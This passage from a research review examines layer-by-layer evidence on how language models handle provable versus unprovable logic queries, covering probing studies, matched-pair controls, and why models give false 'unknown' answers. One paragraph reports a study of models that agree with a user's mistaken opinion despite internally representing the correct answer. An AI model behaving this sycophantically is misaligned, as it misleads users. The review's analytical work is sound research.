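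Refuted items also help separate the absence of a proof from a negative answer. "Anna is short" has the answer "false", but a single derivation establishes that answer. A probe that groups it with "Anna is calm" may be detecting that neither statement is provable, while a probe that groups it with "Anna is busy" may be detecting that the premises settle both.

Adding a third label does not remove the default-answer problem. If a model favors "unknown" as strongly as GPT-5.4 did with reasoning off, "unknown" could be the top-ranked answer from an early layer onward for every kind of question.

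### Measuring an onset

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, give a useful example of how to measure onsets, though they compared reasoning with factual retrieval rather than provable with unprovable statements. They pre-registered the study, fixing their hypotheses and tests in advance, and they clearly mark the one analysis they added later.

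The researchers tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three sets of factual questions and three sets of mathematics problems. For each question, they sampled ten answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They then trained probes to predict from only the activation at the end of the prompt whether this variation would be above the median. The onset is therefore where the activations predict the model's inconsistency, not whether its answer is correct.

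| | Pre-registered test | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Depths tested | 5, at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the layers | 21, at every 5% |
| Onset | first depth with AUROC of at least 0.65 | first depth where it and the next both reach 0.65 |
| Usable combinations of model and question set | 22 | 24 |
| Average delay of reasoning behind retrieval | 13.6 percentage points | 21.3 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.3 to 27.3 | 9.7 to 33.1 |
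| Chance of so large a delay if task type made no difference | 5.2% | 0.4% |

On the coarse grid, every measured onset was 25%, 50% or 75%. Leaving out two late results cut the delay to 6.1 points. On the fine grid, the average onset was 6.8% for retrieval and 28.1% for reasoning. The finer test is more precise, but Ghosh and colleagues designed it after seeing the coarse results, so its 0.4% is weaker confirmation than the same figure from a test planned in advance.

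The rule about consecutive depths guards against false onsets. Each probe had about 100 evaluation questions. With an even split between the two classes, a probe with no information would reach 0.65 at a given depth about once in 200 tries. If the 21 depths were independent, the chance of at least one false onset would be about 10%. Requiring two in a row reduces this risk, though by less than it would under independence, because neighbouring layers have similar activations.

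An early onset may also reflect the wording of the question. Ghosh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the prompt's word frequencies, without using the language model. In nine of the eleven retrieval combinations, the probe at the onset layer did no better than this classifier. The late onsets came mainly from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, where they ranged from 30% to 60%. Onsets on the hardest mathematics problems were between 5% and 15%, so the claim that reasoning has later onsets holds for only some of the reasoning tasks.

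With a fixed cutoff, the measured onset also depends on the signal's strength. If two signals begin at the same layer but one grows more slowly, the slower one will reach 0.65 later. Peak AUROC averaged 0.79 for reasoning and 0.88 for retrieval, and this difference could account for part of the delay. The same problem would arise when comparing the three pairs of labels, so researchers should publish the full curves along with the onsets.

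Ghosh and colleagues could compare the onsets of reasoning and retrieval because these are separate tasks, each with its own consistent and inconsistent questions. Provable and unprovable items are the two classes within one task, so the method could not give them separate onsets. It could compare the onset of the provable–undetermined distinction with that of the refuted–undetermined distinction.

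### Controls for a fair comparison

A study that claims a difference between provable and unprovable items needs at least these controls:

- **Matched pairs.** Near-identical puzzles with opposite labels limit the use of surface cues. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and left only the conclusion, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. For invalid conclusions that swapped the roles of two things while keeping the same words, the figures were 0.592 and 0.915.
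- **Equal depth under a stated definition.** The study should say whether it matches puzzles by backward depth or exhaustion depth, and report the other.
- **Balanced answer words.** Each label should correspond to each answer word equally often. When Villuri and colleagues replaced words with arbitrary letters, Qwen3-4B's AUROC fell as low as 0.03, which means that its scores were almost perfectly reversed. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that changing the option labels from Arabic to Roman numerals lowered Qwen's accuracy at layer 25 from 73% to 57%, although its final accuracy was slightly higher.
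- **Held-out rule structures.** A probe should face rule networks with shapes that were absent from its training data. Villuri and colleagues trained on 29 proof structures, tested on a thirtieth, and repeated this until they had tested all 30.
- **Interventions.** Swapping activations within matched pairs, in both directions, tests whether the distinction that a probe finds affects the answer.

*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used the tuned lens and found that wrong answers tended to settle slightly later than right ones. The correlation was positive in 97% of the cases tested but below 0.3 in 80% of them. If a model makes more mistakes on items with a particular label, its answers to those items could seem to settle later just because more of them are wrong. Comparing only correct answers would remove this effect, but it would keep every unprovable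 item that the model got right by default.

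## Layer-by-layer evidence on provable and unprovable queries

Four studies from 2023 and 2026 measured, layer by layer, how a language model judges whether a conclusion follows from its premises. None plots provable and unprovable items separately, but their pooled results still limit what the results for each label could be. One study's published totals are also enough to calculate how accurately its models answered for each label.

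### Two probing studies from 2023

Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, examined attention instead of the residual stream. They gave LLaMA-7B true-or-false questions from ProofWriter with proofs of at most one step, and recorded the attention from the question to each statement at each layer. They then used a simple classifier to predict from these values which statements belonged to the proof and where in the proof each one stood. The classifier reached its best performance at identifying the proof's statements by layer 2, but kept improving at predicting their positions until the middle layers.

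The early signal was weak in longer puzzles. On a scale where 0 matches an untrained network and 100 is perfect, the score for picking out the useful statements fell from 45 with four statements to 9 with 24. The score for placing them in the proof fell only from 93 to 80. Shared words could explain some of the early signal, since a question about whether Anna is calm shares a word with the rule about calm people. The method also needs a known proof to compare with the attention pattern. An undetermined query has no proof, so the method can't show how a model concludes that none exists.

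Pirozelli, José and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on four logic datasets and then trained a probe at every layer. The model has 24 layers, and its tokens attend in both directions. On three of the datasets, including FOLIO, probes in the lower and middle layers did little better than probes on a model with no logic training, and accuracy rose steeply only in the last few layers. They probed only the token that the model's classifier uses for its answer, so other tokens could have held the information in earlier layers. Two of the datasets have an undetermined label, but the reported accuracy combines all labels.

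The fourth dataset was SimpleLogic, which uses the puzzle format of Zhang and colleagues. Probe accuracy again rose in the first layers, and Pirozelli and colleagues suspect that the model relied on simple statistics such as the number of premises. Their other results fit this explanation. Before the model was trained on logic, a probe got 61% of SimpleLogic items right, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. On the other three datasets, probes of this model barely beat a constant answer. After the model was fine-tuned on SimpleLogic, a probe still reached only 51% accuracy on RuleTaker, another two-label dataset of facts and rules.

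### Clues to the label

A model can count rules without applying them, so a clue like the number of rules may produce the right answer several layers before any reasoning could. Vompa and Tammet tried to remove such clues before measuring layers. They used two of Zhang and colleagues' puzzle generators. The first draws facts, rules and a query at random, then finds the label by forward chaining. The second starts with a choice of which statements will be true, arranges them in levels, writes rules that lead from each level to the next, and hides this structure among distracting rules. They trained on the random puzzles and used the hierarchical ones to test whether the models had learned something more general.

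The table shows how strongly several features correlate with the label. A positive number means that provable queries tend to have more of the feature.

| Feature | Random puzzles, original | Random puzzles, with matched pairs | Hierarchical puzzles, original | Hierarchical puzzles, with matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | 0.019 | 0.416 | 0.004 |
| Ratio of rules to facts | −0.139 | −0.100 | 0.437 | 0.003 |
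| Occurrences of the query | 0.431 | 0.078 | −0.068 | −0.026 |
| Rules that conclude the query | 0.486 | 0.131 | 0.090 | −0.022 |

The last feature has a direct logical connection to the label, because a query that is neither a given fact nor the conclusion of any rule cannot be provable.

To make a matched pair, Vompa and Tammet change a puzzle just enough to reverse its label. In the Anna puzzle, removing "trusted people are busy" makes "Anna is busy" unprovable. Adding "patient people are busy", which doesn't apply to Anna, then restores the number of rules and the number that conclude "busy". For the opposite change, they could add "trusted people are calm", which makes "Anna is calm" provable, and remove the original rule about calm people. Random puzzles often have several ways to prove the query, so making it unprovable may take many removals.

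The correlations shrink because they have the opposite sign in the altered puzzles. For the number of rules in random puzzles, the correlation is 0.277 in the originals and −0.247 in the altered versions. Vompa and Tammet point out that a model could learn to recognise which puzzles are altered and interpret the number of rules accordingly. Matched pairs therefore make this clue harder to use but do not remove it completely.

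The clues made a large difference to the simplest models, which learned only to give direct answers and in which each token attended only to earlier ones. Without matched pairs, an 8-layer model of this kind solved 87.9% of random puzzles but only 56.8% of hierarchical ones, where guessing would get about 50%. With the pairs, its accuracy on random puzzles fell to 55.7%. Much of its accuracy without the pairs probably came from the clues, although the pairs also made training harder.

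In the best models, tokens in the problem could attend in both directions, and training covered both the direct answer and a written forward-chaining trace. A mask hid the trace from the direct answer, so the model could not copy the trace's conclusion. When training also included matched pairs, an 8-layer model reached 98.4% on random puzzles and 85.7% on hierarchical ones. Across three training runs with equal amounts of data, the pairs raised average accuracy on hierarchical puzzles from 76.9% to 85.1%, but accuracy varied widely among the runs without them.

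### When the readout settles

Vompa and Tammet applied their aligned readout to the query token after each layer of an 8-layer model and recorded the readout's confidence in the correct answer. They tested depths 0 to 6 on puzzles where every rule has one condition and on puzzles where every rule has three. For each layer, they plotted the median confidence and the range containing the middle half of the items.

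With one condition per rule, the lower edge converged by about layer log₂ δ, rounded up, where δ is the puzzle's depth. With three conditions, it converged only at layer δ. For puzzles of depth 6, these are layers 3 and 6. A model that joined rules together would show the first pattern, and a model that used forward chaining would show the second.

Shallower models failed where this pattern predicts they would. At depth 6, a 4-layer model got 92% of the one-condition puzzles right but 60% of the three-condition ones. An 8-layer model got 95% and 81% right. Adding conditions also changes other features of a puzzle, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of steps.

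In another experiment, the model applied a single layer eight times in succession. On random puzzles of depth 6, the readout settled before the sixth pass, which Vompa and Tammet interpret as a sign of shortcuts. On hierarchical puzzles of the same depth, it settled at the sixth pass or later. The commitment layer can therefore change with the type of puzzle even when the model and depth stay the same.

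Vompa and Tammet also applied the readout to every token in the problem. It was better at identifying provable intermediate statements in models with more layers. In the Anna puzzle, the readout would mark "helpful" and "trusted" as provable at their own tokens. Forward chaining would produce this pattern, whereas joining "kind people are helpful" and "helpful people are trusted" into one rule would not mark "helpful" as true of Anna. They conclude that the models may combine the two methods.

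#### What the pooled curves can show

These curves all show confidence in the correct answer, whichever label that is, but they still limit how late the typical provable or unprovable query can settle. Vompa and Tammet's evaluation data has 500 provable and 500 unprovable queries at each depth. If three quarters of such a set have settled by layer 6, at most 250 queries have not, so at least half of each group must have settled. Unless the puzzles used for the curves had a different balance of labels, the typical unprovable query did not need many more layers than its exhaustion depth.

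The same curves could hide an unprovable answer that arrives much earlier. In this invented example, every item in a group settles at the same layer:

| Provable items settle at layer | Unprovable items settle at layer | Lower edge converges at layer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |

A model that tests for exhaustion would fit the first row. A model that answers "unprovable" by default, or whose backward search quickly reaches a dead end, would fit the second. The published result about the lower edge cannot be used to distinguish between the two rows. Vompa and Tammet have released their code and models, so another researcher could separate the curves by label without training a new model, although a default answer could still make the model appear to reach one label at an early layer.

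### Extra layers and written reasoning

The table compares the percentage of correct answers from direct answering and from written reasoning on hierarchical puzzles with up to 30 statements. Training covered depths up to 6.

| Layers | Direct, depth 0–6 | Written, depth 0–6 | Direct, depth 7–12 | Written, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
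| 48 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 76.2 | 93.9 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

Vompa and Tammet counted the gap as closed once direct answers came within one percentage point of written reasoning at every puzzle depth and stayed there in all larger models. At the puzzle depths used in training, this took 48 layers for the hierarchical puzzles and 16 for the random ones. Forward chaining should need only about six layers, and Vompa and Tammet do not fully explain the difference. Widening the network didn't have the same effect as adding layers. An 8-layer model with 16 attention heads instead of four reached 90.6% on the hierarchical puzzles. Without written traces in training, 16-layer and 32-layer models did worse than an 8-layer one.

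Pooled accuracy is most informative about each label when it is very high. The 128-layer model got almost every puzzle right within the trained depths, so it must have been reliable on both provable and unprovable queries. The 8-layer model got 14.3% of puzzles wrong, so its reliability could differ greatly between the two. If the labels were equally common and all the errors fell on one of them, its accuracy would be about 71% on that label and 100% on the other.

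Open models with about 30 billion parameters did much worse without special training. Vompa and Tammet gave them one worked example and asked for only "provable" or "unprovable". Accuracy fell to about 50% on hierarchical puzzles from depth 2 onwards, and to below 70% on random puzzles beyond depth 2. When it wrote out its reasoning, Qwen3-30B stayed above 90% on both types.

A model could score 50% on two equally common labels by guessing at random, always answering "provable" or always answering "unprovable". The published results do not show which happened. The model's activations could also separate the labels well while its answers remained at chance, as happened in Villuri and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-0.6B.

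### Hallucinated and missed deductions

Vompa and Tammet also counted mistakes in the written traces of models trained on random puzzles and tested on hierarchical ones. They distinguished hallucinated deductions, which derive facts the premises do not support, from missed deductions, where the model fails to derive a fact the premises do support. Without matched pairs in training, hallucinated deductions were more common. Letting tokens attend in both directions reduced total errors, but most were still hallucinations. Adding matched pairs made the two kinds about equally common.

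With Horn rules, a hallucinated deduction can make an unprovable query look provable, while a missed deduction can only make a provable query look unprovable. Hallucinations outnumber missed deductions early on, which suggests a risk of false claims of provability. Matched pairs seem to reduce this risk.

However, the error counts do not show how often either false answer occurred. A hallucinated fact may not affect the answer, or may produce the right answer to a provable query for the wrong reason. A missed deduction does not change the answer when the query is unprovable. Opportunities for error also differ in number, because traces for unprovable queries run until the rules are exhausted. Vompa and Tammet do not divide the errors by label, and the counts describe written reasoning, which may fail differently from a direct answer.

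Further training with reinforcement learning could also change the balance between the two kinds of error. After training with GRPO, the two were about equally common, and performance on unfamiliar puzzles did not improve. With FlowRL, most errors were missed deductions, and accuracy fell as depth increased. Missed deductions should make a model more likely to claim falsely that a query is unprovable, but confirming this would require separate counts for each label.

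### Valid and invalid conclusions in Qwen3

Villuri and colleagues studied pretrained language models on logic written in ordinary English. Their 600 arguments come from 30 proof structures of 8 to 16 steps, each rewritten for 20 topics. The model receives the premises and a candidate conclusion, and must answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. On this test, Qwen3-0.6B always answered YES, although a probe could separate valid from invalid conclusions.

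Each of the 600 invalid conclusions in that test is a valid conclusion with a single edit. Villuri and colleagues used fixed rules to make 503 more invalid conclusions. The examples below are adapted to the Anna puzzle and similar cases.

| Edit | Example | Items | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed polarity | "Anna is busy" becomes "Anna is not busy" | 527 | 0.985 |
| Negated main clause, by rule | "Anna is busy" becomes "it is not the case that Anna is busy" | 329 | 0.994 |
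| "Some" changed to "every" | "some people are busy" becomes "every person is busy" | 106 | 0.975 |
| Roles swapped | "Anna trusts Bob" becomes "Bob trusts Anna" | 46 | 0.917 |
| Parts of two clauses exchanged | "Anna is busy and Bob is calm" becomes "Bob is busy and Anna is calm" | 27 | 0.864 |
| One name replaced by another | "Anna is busy" becomes "Bob is busy" | 68 | 0.76 to 0.81 |

The first two edits turn a provable conclusion into a refuted one if the premises are consistent. The other four may produce an undetermined conclusion, but Villuri and colleagues checked only that the premises don't entail it. The word "invalid" therefore covers both refuted and undetermined conclusions.

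The probe was least accurate on the smallest groups, where undetermined conclusions are more likely. Models may represent undetermined conclusions less clearly, but wording could also explain the lower accuracy. A probe given no premises still scored 0.933 on negated conclusions, so many of these must have been recognizable as wrong from their wording alone. The high score for changes from "some" to "every" also counts against a simple division between refuted and undetermined conclusions.

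The layer curve combines the different edits and rises mainly between layers 4 and 16. It starts low even though the input contained easy clues, since a measure of how many words the conclusion shared with the premises reached 0.759 without using the model. In the earliest layers, that information had apparently not yet reached the tokens that the probe read, at least in a form the probe could use.

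Some of the rise after layer 4 may therefore come from surface clues reaching those tokens. Villuri and colleagues report only an overall score for their test without premises, not a score for each layer, so it does not show where the part that depends on the premises appears. A second task gives a better indication because the statement being judged contains no clue to whether it is true. The model reads a list of moves on a grid and judges a statement about the final position. For paths of two or three moves, the probe again did best at layer 18, although its AUROC was only 0.704. The moves refute any wrong position, so this task does not include undetermined statements either.

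#### Accuracy for each label

Villuri and colleagues give overall accuracy and the number of YES and NO answers, which together reveal the accuracy for each label. Qwen3-4B, for instance, made 82 errors and answered YES 618 times, when 600 conclusions were valid. It must have accepted 50 invalid conclusions and rejected 32 valid ones. The same calculation gives these percentages:

| Model and conditions | Valid conclusions right | Invalid conclusions right |
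|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, question only | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, four worked examples | 82 | 81 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, extended reasoning | 99 | 82 |
| Qwen3-4B, question only | 95 | 92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, question only | 92 | 92 |

Only the smallest model failed completely on invalid conclusions, and only when given the question alone. Without any examples, Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) each did almost equally well on valid and invalid conclusions.

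With extended reasoning, Qwen3-0.6B rejected almost no valid conclusions but still accepted nearly one in five invalid ones. Nearly all of its improvement over its results with four worked examples was on valid conclusions. The model may be better at following a correct proof than at noticing that one is missing, but a remaining tendency to answer YES would produce the same imbalance.

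## The late rise of "unknown" in the output layers

Most of the layer measurements so far came from two-label tasks, where "unknown" was not a possible answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added that answer to true-or-false logic questions and tracked the word through the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. They argue that many false "unknown" answers come from the prompt, and that late layers override a correct answer the model already has. Their behavioural results partly support the claim about the prompt, but their layer measurements do not show that the model had a correct answer to override.

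### Adding the option

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Ling and colleagues gave three models 1,000 problems whose premises prove the conclusion either true or false. Half came from FOLIO and half from FLD's synthetic puzzles, with equal numbers of true and false conclusions. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. One prompt allowed only "true" and "false". The other added a third option, "unknown" for FLD and "uncertain" for FOLIO, which was never correct.

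| Model | Data | Correct without the option | Correct with the option | "Unknown" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0 | 75.4 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9 | 23.2 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2 | 72.0 | 22.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5 | 54.1 | 38.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0 | 79.2 | 15.4 |

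On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 points and the models answered "unknown" to 34.5% of the items. On 600 undetermined items, they answered "unknown" 85.1% of the time. They can therefore distinguish determined from undetermined items to some extent, but if the three labels were equally common, only about 55% of their "unknown" answers would be right.

These figures may not hold for the public versions of the models. Ling and colleagues say that a partner company hosted the models on its own hardware, and that the hosted models performed very differently from the public versions. The researchers say they are looking into why.

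Renaming the third option made little difference. Models chose "Triangular" or "Cerulean" at rates within 6.2 points of the rate for "unknown". Ling and colleagues conclude that the trigger is the presence of an extra option, not its meaning. But they changed only the label, and the instruction still asked whether the statement was "true, false, or undetermined". A model could work out by elimination that "Cerulean" stood for "undetermined", and one response described the word as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The result shows that the word "unknown" isn't essential. To show that any extra option would have the same effect, they would have to add "Cerulean" to a prompt that never mentions undetermined statements.

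The same problem affects the comparison with multiple-choice questions. Adding "unknown" as a fifth option to science, medical and general-knowledge questions, and to a set of logic questions, lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. The instruction in those prompts did not change, and nothing suggested that a question might lack an answer. In a logic puzzle, by contrast, "undetermined" is a real third possibility that the model has to rule out.

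### How many of these answers the models already had

To find out whether the models could have answered, Ling and colleagues went back to the items that had drawn a false "unknown" and made the models choose between "true" and "false". The models were right 66% of the time. Some of those answers must be lucky guesses, so the paper assumes that a model either has the answer or guesses with a 50% chance of success. If α is the share of items where it has the answer, and P is its accuracy when forced to choose, then

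P = α + (1 − α) × ½, so α = 2P − 1 = 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32.

By this estimate, the models had the answer in about a third of the cases where they wrongly answered "unknown". The share ranged from about 5% for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, where forced accuracy was 52.5%, to 67% for the model and dataset with the highest forced accuracy.

Ling and colleagues call 32% a strict lower bound, but it depends on the assumption about guessing. If a model answers "false" whenever it finds no proof, and 60% of the items in question are refuted, its guesses would be right 60% of the time and α would fall to about 15%. Refuted items may well be overrepresented, since GPT-5.4 with reasoning off called refuted items "unknown" far more often than provable ones in QMFOL. The estimate could also be too low, because a model with a faulty derivation does worse than a coin toss.

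The rerun also continued the same conversation, with a new message that told the model to pay more attention and said that the question "can be reasoned out based on objective factors". This help might have let a model find a proof it had missed when it answered "unknown".

The published averages allow an estimate without that help. Accuracy fell 19.8 points, from 79.3% without the "unknown" option to 59.5% with it, and the models answered "unknown" on 34.5% of items. If gains and losses on the other items cancelled out, the models had correctly answered 57% (19.8/34.5) of those "unknown" items when they lacked the option. The same formula then gives α ≈ 0.15, about half the paper's estimate.

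Wrong answers were also much more likely than right ones to turn into "unknown". Adding the option reduced wrong answers from 20.7% of items to about 6%, a net drop of roughly 70%, while right answers fell by a quarter. The models tended to choose "unknown" where they were less reliable, as one would expect if it partly expressed uncertainty.

Other work supports a role for uncertainty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions and measured the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain and a prompt that advised caution. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, although every question had a correct answer. Its confidence in the first round predicted abstention much better than measures of the question's difficulty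 or wording did. An added option can therefore increase abstention while the model's confidence still affects which questions it declines.

Two other results are weaker evidence about the cause than Ling and colleagues suggest. When they asked models to explain a false "unknown", the explanations cited missing information in the question, rather than the model's own ability, at least 94.6% of the time. A model that had overlooked a proof would give the same explanation. When they repeated the questions three times, models answered "unknown" every time on 66.1% of the affected items, compared with 8.2% if each answer were an independent draw. This rules out random noise, but we would expect persistence from either a bias or a missed proof, because a hard puzzle stays hard on each attempt.

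### Difficulty and model size

False "unknown" answers became more common as FLD proofs grew longer. The rank correlation between the number of proof steps and answering "unknown" was 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Even on proofs of one to three steps, the rate sometimes exceeded 20%. Longer proofs offer more chances to miss an inference, so ordinary reasoning failure and a bias that worsens with difficulty explain the trend equally well. Undetermined items have no proof steps to count, so the result does not show whether a greater exhaustion depth makes them harder to recognise.

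Ling and colleagues compared four sizes of Gemma 4 before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. In the two smallest models, tuning raised both accuracy and the rate of false "unknown" answers. On FLD, that rate rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points for each point of accuracy gained. As size increased, the rate fell in the tuned models and rose in the untuned ones, so the two largest models had similar rates before and after tuning.

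Very small models behave less predictably. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) added "Cannot be determined" as an option to school science questions that all have an answer. The 135-million-parameter version of SmolLM2 chose that option 36.5% of the time, the 360-million version 93.4%, and the 1.7-billion version 7.1%. Ling and colleagues found a small effect on multiple-choice questions, but these questions were also multiple-choice, so that finding does not extend to every model.

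The content of the training examples matters as well. On an easier set of science questions, the largest SmolLM2 model chose the added option 14% of the time, and 3.2% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. When examples of choosing an "unknown" option made up 1% to 7% of Rath's training data, the rate rose to between 63% and 95%. When the option was absent, most of these models still answered about as accurately as the original. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model to take the option whenever it appears, but doesn't always.

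A model that gives fewer false "unknown" answers also may not be better at recognizing unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets, including questions with false premises or missing information. Increasing model size helped little, and training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average.

### The written reasoning

If a model reaches the right answer and then overrides it, its written reasoning should contain that answer. Ling and colleagues tested this with DeBERTa, a separate language model trained to judge whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. They gave it each reasoning trace and the statement being judged. It failed to recover the correct label from 34.4% of traces without the "unknown" option and 37.0% with it. This increase is much smaller than the drop in the models' own accuracy.

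However, the traces were uninformative on the items where the models wrongly answered "unknown". DeBERTa assigned the correct label to 40.6% of these traces, the opposite label to 37.4% and neither to 22.1%. When it assigned a definite label, it was right 52.0% of the time, not reliably different from chance (p = 0.26). Ling and colleagues acknowledge this and say they do not claim that every abstention hides a recoverable answer.

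Even the small share of undecided readings may be misleading. Many traces were too long for DeBERTa, so Ling and colleagues split them into overlapping sections and used the label from the section with the strongest evidence for or against the statement. A trace could therefore receive a definite label because of a possibility that was later abandoned, even if its final conclusion was that nothing follows.

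The paper's two worked cases show the difficulty. In one, the premises imply that Jack is human and state that he is either a human or a phone. The question is whether he is a thing and an iPhone. If "either…or" means he cannot be both, Jack is not a phone, so the statement is false. GPT-5.4-nano's reasoning showed only that he could be a human without being an iPhone, and it answered "uncertain". Ling and colleagues count this reasoning as a refutation, but a single countermodel shows only that the premises do not prove the statement, not that they refute it. The model's answer therefore matched its incomplete reasoning.

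In the second case, the question is whether a character named Kendra is presidential. Without the "unknown" option, GPT-5.4-nano combined five facts into a proof. With the option, it wrote that no fact directly stated the condition it needed, and soon concluded that nothing followed. The option seems to have changed how far the model searched. A late override would not explain this failure, because it appears in the text long before the final answer word.

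### The logit-lens experiment

The layer measurements come from different models and a different kind of prompt. Ling and colleagues used three variants of Olmo-3-7B and asked for one word, with no written reasoning. One prompt offered PROVED and DISPROVED. The other also offered UNKNOWN and explained when to choose it. At the last token of each prompt, they applied the logit lens to all 33 layers and recorded the score

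s(l) = log P(UNKNOWN) − log[P(PROVED) + P(DISPROVED)],

where the probabilities are the lens's readings at layer l. They then calculated how much this score rose when the prompt included UNKNOWN.

| Olmo-3-7B variant | Training | Average rise, layers 26–33 | Rise at layer 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | pretraining only | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Instruct-SFT | base model plus instruction tuning | 13.9 | 11.7 |
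| RL-Zero-General | base model plus reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The sharp rise occurred only in the last eight layers. In the instruction-tuned model, the average over those layers was higher than the final value, so the effect must have peaked before the last layer.

If the logarithms are natural, a rise of 11.7 multiplies the odds of UNKNOWN against the other two answers by about 120,000. We can't tell from the rise alone whether the model chose UNKNOWN. If the score rose from −15 to −3.3, for example, the other two answers together would still be 27 times as likely as UNKNOWN. The figure measures the difference between two prompts, so it doesn't identify the commitment layer for "unknown".

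Ling and colleagues attribute most of the effect to instruction tuning. The variants differ greatly, but they gave the base model plain text and the other two a chat format, which could also affect the scores. The model trained with reinforcement learning may have been about to write something other than an answer word, in which case its relative scores for the three labels would mean little.

A second comparison, using only the prompt that offered UNKNOWN as an option, was between items the model had wrongly labeled "unknown" and items it got wrong even without that option. At the last layer, the average score for UNKNOWN differed between the two groups by 1.0 in the instruction-tuned model and by less in the other two models. These small differences suggest that much of the rise comes from the prompt rather than the individual item.

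### Was there a correct answer to override?

Ling and colleagues concede that they did not read "true" or "false" from the middle layers. They infer that those layers contained the correct answer because the score for UNKNOWN had not yet risen, and because the models in the rerun could often answer correctly. But a low UNKNOWN score does not imply that the correct answer is present, and the rerun used other models, which wrote out their reasoning.

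A more basic difference between the prompts is that only one contains the word whose score the experiment tracks. Naming an answer can raise its probability without improving the model's judgement. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) found that listing the possible answers in the prompt raised their combined probability in OPT 30B from 0.74% to 44.67%, while accuracy fell from 33.0% to 31.5%. That increase in probability is about 4.7 in log-odds, close to the rise in Olmo's base model. The match is only suggestive because the tasks and measures differ, but an effect of this size does not require an override.

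The rise may also appear late because of the method. In early layers, the logit lens often gives words that seem unrelated to the final answer, as Lincroft and colleagues note. Late rises are also not unique to "unknown". *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found that in a 28-layer model, the lens gave the words being tracked almost no probability until layer 22, whether or not the prompt told the model to avoid them. Those last six layers are about a fifth of the network, and Olmo's last eight are about a quarter.

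A model can also use information many layers before the logit lens shows it. *MicroLens* (2026) compared the logit lens with an alternative lens on questions that require an intermediate step, such as working out that Dallas is in Texas. The alternative could read the intermediate idea at layer 7, while the logit lens could read it only at layer 22. Swapping "Texas" for another state at layer 7 redirected the answer 92% to 98% of the time. Olmo may likewise distinguish undetermined from settled items well before layer 26 without the score for UNKNOWN showing it.

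Unlike the Olmo experiment, *In-Context Fixation* (2026) provides direct evidence of a late override, by detecting the correct answer in the middle of the network and then observing its loss. It studied Llama-3.2-1B on classification tasks in which the labels of the worked examples led the model to wrong answers. The logit lens ranked the correct answer first on nearly every item at layers 9 to 11 of 16, but on none by layer 14. With normal examples, the share also fell, but only to 49%. Activation patching located the effect in the same late layers, although the strongest effect from a single layer was only 6.7%.

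Such overrides may not occur in every model. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used the lens to study models that agree with a user's mistaken opinion. In Gemma-2-2B, the signal for the correct response peaked at 73% of the network's depth and then weakened. In Mistral-7B it peaked at 94%, and in Llama-3.1-70B it kept growing to the last layer. The three models come from different families, so size may not explain the difference.

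Kumaran and colleagues provide some evidence that the choice to abstain begins to form before the last layers. They steered Gemma 3 27B by adding or subtracting an activation pattern associated with confidence in its middle layers. The abstention rate was 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. About half of the additional answers were right, compared with 25% from random choice. The pattern came partly from differences in the probability of abstaining, so it may have encoded a preference for answering as well as confidence. The experiment also used factual questions rather than logic problems, and a change in the middle layers can still act through later ones. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the last layers alone produce the abstention.

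### The missing curves

A fair test of when "unknown" emerges would use one prompt, offering all three answers, for provable, refuted and undetermined items. Because the word UNKNOWN would appear in every prompt, naming it could not explain a difference between the labels. At each layer, a researcher could then calculate

gap(l) = average s(l) on undetermined items − average s(l) on settled items.

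A gap that opened at layer 12 would show that the distinction affects the output words well before the late rise. If the gap opened only at layer 26, the distinction might emerge late, or it might exist earlier in a form the lens can't detect.

Ling and colleagues do not publish these curves. One of their plots compares the two prompts with all items combined, and the other compares two groups of settled items. They report using 800 items to compare the prompts but do not describe the mix. That total matches the 500 settled and 300 undetermined items they drew from FLD, so they may already have the readings needed to separate the labels. They also find that models answer "unknown" far more often to undetermined items than to settled ones, but this result comes from final answers in other models, and they report no layer-by-layer equivalent.

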